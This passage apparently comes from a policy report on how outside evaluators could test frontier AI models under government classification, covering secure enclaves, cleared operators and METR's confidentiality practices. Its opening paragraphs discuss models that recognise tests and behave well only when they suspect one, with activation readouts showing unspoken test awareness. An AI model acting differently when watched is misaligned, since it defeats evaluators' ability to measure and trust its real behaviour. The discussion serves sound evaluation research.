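Models that recognise tests cause a deeper problem, because the 300-trial calculation assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in real use. If a model behaved well in 288 of the 300 trials (96%, the rate that AISI found) only because it suspected a test, just the other 12 would show how it behaves without that suspicion. Twelve trials without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at 22%, not 1%. This is a worst case, since a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour.

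A model's written reasoning may not show that it is aware of being tested. Apollo Research cites work in which Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's activations into text. The text showed signs of this awareness 16% of the time, although the model had never mentioned it. A cleared operator could test a version of the model that is less aware of being tested, as Apollo recommends, but only if the agency had built one.

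Stephen Casper and colleagues made an early case for deeper access in 2024. Charnock and colleagues cite it to support the claim that such access can reveal dangerous abilities and weaknesses that would otherwise stay hidden. An outsider could in principle write code to examine a model's activations and let an enclave run it, but would need to know a good deal about the model's design to write that code. The researcher in the 2024 trial could see GPT-2's whole design because it was public, and Trask and colleagues left the problem of hiding a model's design to future work.

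Detailed results can also give away secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators may be able to work out a model's size and structure from the probabilities it assigns to words. An agency would therefore have a legitimate reason to withhold some of the numbers that make an evaluation more precise.

Any new equipment would also need official approval before it could run in a classified facility. Enclaves would be especially difficult to use there because the 2024 trial relied on online services from Nvidia and Microsoft to check the hardware's signatures, and a classified network could not reach those services. Charnock and colleagues also say the method still required everyone to be online at once. An agency could run its own checking service, but outsiders would then have to trust the agency again, unless it released the signatures for them to check.

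Frontier models may also be too large for one protected chip. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that protected GPUs could not yet share a single model. Trask and colleagues warned that larger groups of chips might leak information through the timing of their communications. Having an operator run the tests on the agency's existing computers avoids most of these problems, so it is the easiest option to start with.

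### METR's own secrecy measures

Even an uncleared evaluator would have secrets to protect, such as unpublished tests and results awaiting release. METR, for example, already labels its documents and Slack channels with one of six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. It gives unreleased models animal codenames, such as "playful-panda", and staff call the model's developer the "playful-panda lab". The researchers on each evaluation keep their code in a separate private copy.

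METR gives new staff one-to-one training, in which a colleague asks awkward questions to see whether they give anything away. It also keeps a log of slips and near misses. In its policy, METR warns staff about calendar entries that appear on meeting-room screens, and about betting on public forecasting sites when they have inside knowledge. It also tells them not to confirm that METR *lacks* access to a model, because people could work out the truth by elimination. Government agencies refuse to confirm or deny secret programmes for much the same reason.

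These are good habits, but few would satisfy the official rules by themselves.

| Official requirement | METR's closest measure | Would it be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Need-to-know | Access only for researchers on the project | No, but the practice is similar; the government would have to agree that each person needs the information |
| Classification markings | Six confidentiality labels | No; staff would have to use the government's markings |
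| Personnel clearance | Background and reference checks | No; the government must investigate and approve each person |
| Protection against insiders | Separate projects, activity logs and automatic alerts | Partly; METR would also need a cleared US citizen in charge |
| Approved computers | Managed laptops, security keys and encrypted files | No; the government would have to approve the system for classified work |
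| Secure rooms | Warnings about poor soundproofing | No; SCI and special access programs need accredited rooms |

METR also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an outside auditor has examined the design of its security controls at one point in time. The certification may reassure a company deciding whether to share a model, but it doesn't replace a facility clearance.

If a cleared operator ran METR's tests, METR would not need to meet most of these requirements, because no classified information would reach its offices. Its existing measures could protect the tests until the operator received them. The main danger would be that the operator accidentally sent back a result that officials later decided was classified. METR's laptops, Slack messages and backups might then contain a government secret, so it would be sensible to receive results on a separate computer and wait for written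 confirmation that they are unclassified before copying them.
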